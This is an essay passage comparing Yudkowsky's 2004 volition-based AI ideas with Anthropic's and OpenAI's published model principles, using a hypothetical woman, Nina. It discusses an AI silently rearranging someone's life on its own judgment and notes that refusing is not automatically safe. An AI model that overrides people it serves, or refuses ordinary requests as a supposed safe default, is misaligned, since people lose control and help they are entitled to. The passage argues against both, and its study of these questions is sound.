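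Switching off carries risks too. Yudkowsky writes that people can say "No" at any point before the final decision and "humanity will be no worse off than before". But he argues in the same paper that careless AI projects are likely to kill everyone. If so, saying "No" returns people to a situation he considers extremely dangerous, and he admits that it might be better to continue with an imperfect design than to give up and let humanity perish. B is then enormous, and a judge should be very confident before switching off.

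Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to win people over by explaining itself. In his answers to readers' questions, he guesses that the AI would hurt humanity by arguing with people or even displaying its reasoning. He thinks people should work out their own philosophies. If they got into the habit of consulting their extrapolated volition, they might one day ask it a question and learn that they had no other way left to find the answer.

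This is a real danger, but explaining nothing is also risky. If the AI rearranges Nina's life towards a silent year without explaining why, she has no explanation to agree with, and she loses her best chance to notice that it has misunderstood her. Yudkowsky hoped that the problem would be temporary, and that as people became wiser, their decisions would move closer to their volitions until a direct vote could replace the extrapolation.

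### What friends and chatbots may do

Until then, Nina's helpers are mostly other people, and Yudkowsky would have them go no further than she would readily agree to. If she says she has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred was protesting.

A friend could therefore tell Nina once that some time alone might do her good, and then drop it. The same friend could knock a glass of bleach out of a man's hand without asking, because the man would be grateful as soon as he learned it was bleach.

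The rule limits overriding people, but it doesn't require obeying them. Yudkowsky describes giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why a wish is dangerous, but grants it when Fred angrily orders the genie to stop talking. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. A friend who thinks Nina's plan will get her killed can refuse to help and still leave the decision to her.

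Modern chatbots fall somewhere between friends and the AI of 2004. They talk with a great many people, often about private matters, and have to guess what each person wants from a few lines of text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants its chatbot Claude to have. It includes a test close to reflective endorsement, in which reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection".

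Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn how to write it, and can then depend on Claude without harm. That changes if they have said they want to improve their own programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

Unlike the rule for friends, this doesn't require the person to agree with anything at the time. Claude has to estimate what they would approve of after thinking it over. Their satisfaction is a poor guide, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave unusually high ratings to conversations that could disempower them. Someone might also endorse their dependence on Claude because a year of it had shaped their judgement. On a cautious reading, Claude would ask what the person would have said at the start of that year if given an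 accurate description of it.

The rules on influence mainly concern methods. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening, so the definition depends partly on a hypothetical. Claude could therefore give Nina good arguments for the silent year, but it could not frighten her into going by exaggerating what the noise was doing to her.

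Under other parts of the constitution, Claude should stay close to what people ask for. It should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it that way. This is almost the rule for friends, except that Claude can also consider, to a limited extent, goals people haven't mentioned. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it doesn't have to fix them.

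Anthropic also treats stopping and acting differently, and this distinction has the same limits as the 2004 rule. If the company genuinely asks Claude to pause or stop an action, Claude should comply even if it disagrees, partly because doing nothing is rarely harmful. Anthropic also generally judges possible harms from Claude's unrequested actions more strictly than those from requested ones. But it says an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, because a person who needs medical or legal information can suffer from not getting it. Pausing a long computing task is more like postponing the cabin, while refusing to tell someone which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is more like withholding the antibiotic.

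OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, puts more emphasis on instructions in its published principles. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a guide to how its models should behave, describes the assistant as fundamentally a tool and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. Instead, they should follow a chain of command, which combines the Model Spec with relevant instructions from the company, developers and users, even when people would dispute the outcome. OpenAI justifies this by the value it places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

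The two companies would probably want much the same thing for Nina, though they start from different premises. If she asked a chatbot to book a week in a crowded villa with eleven friends, it might mention that she had complained of never having time to think, but it should then book the villa.
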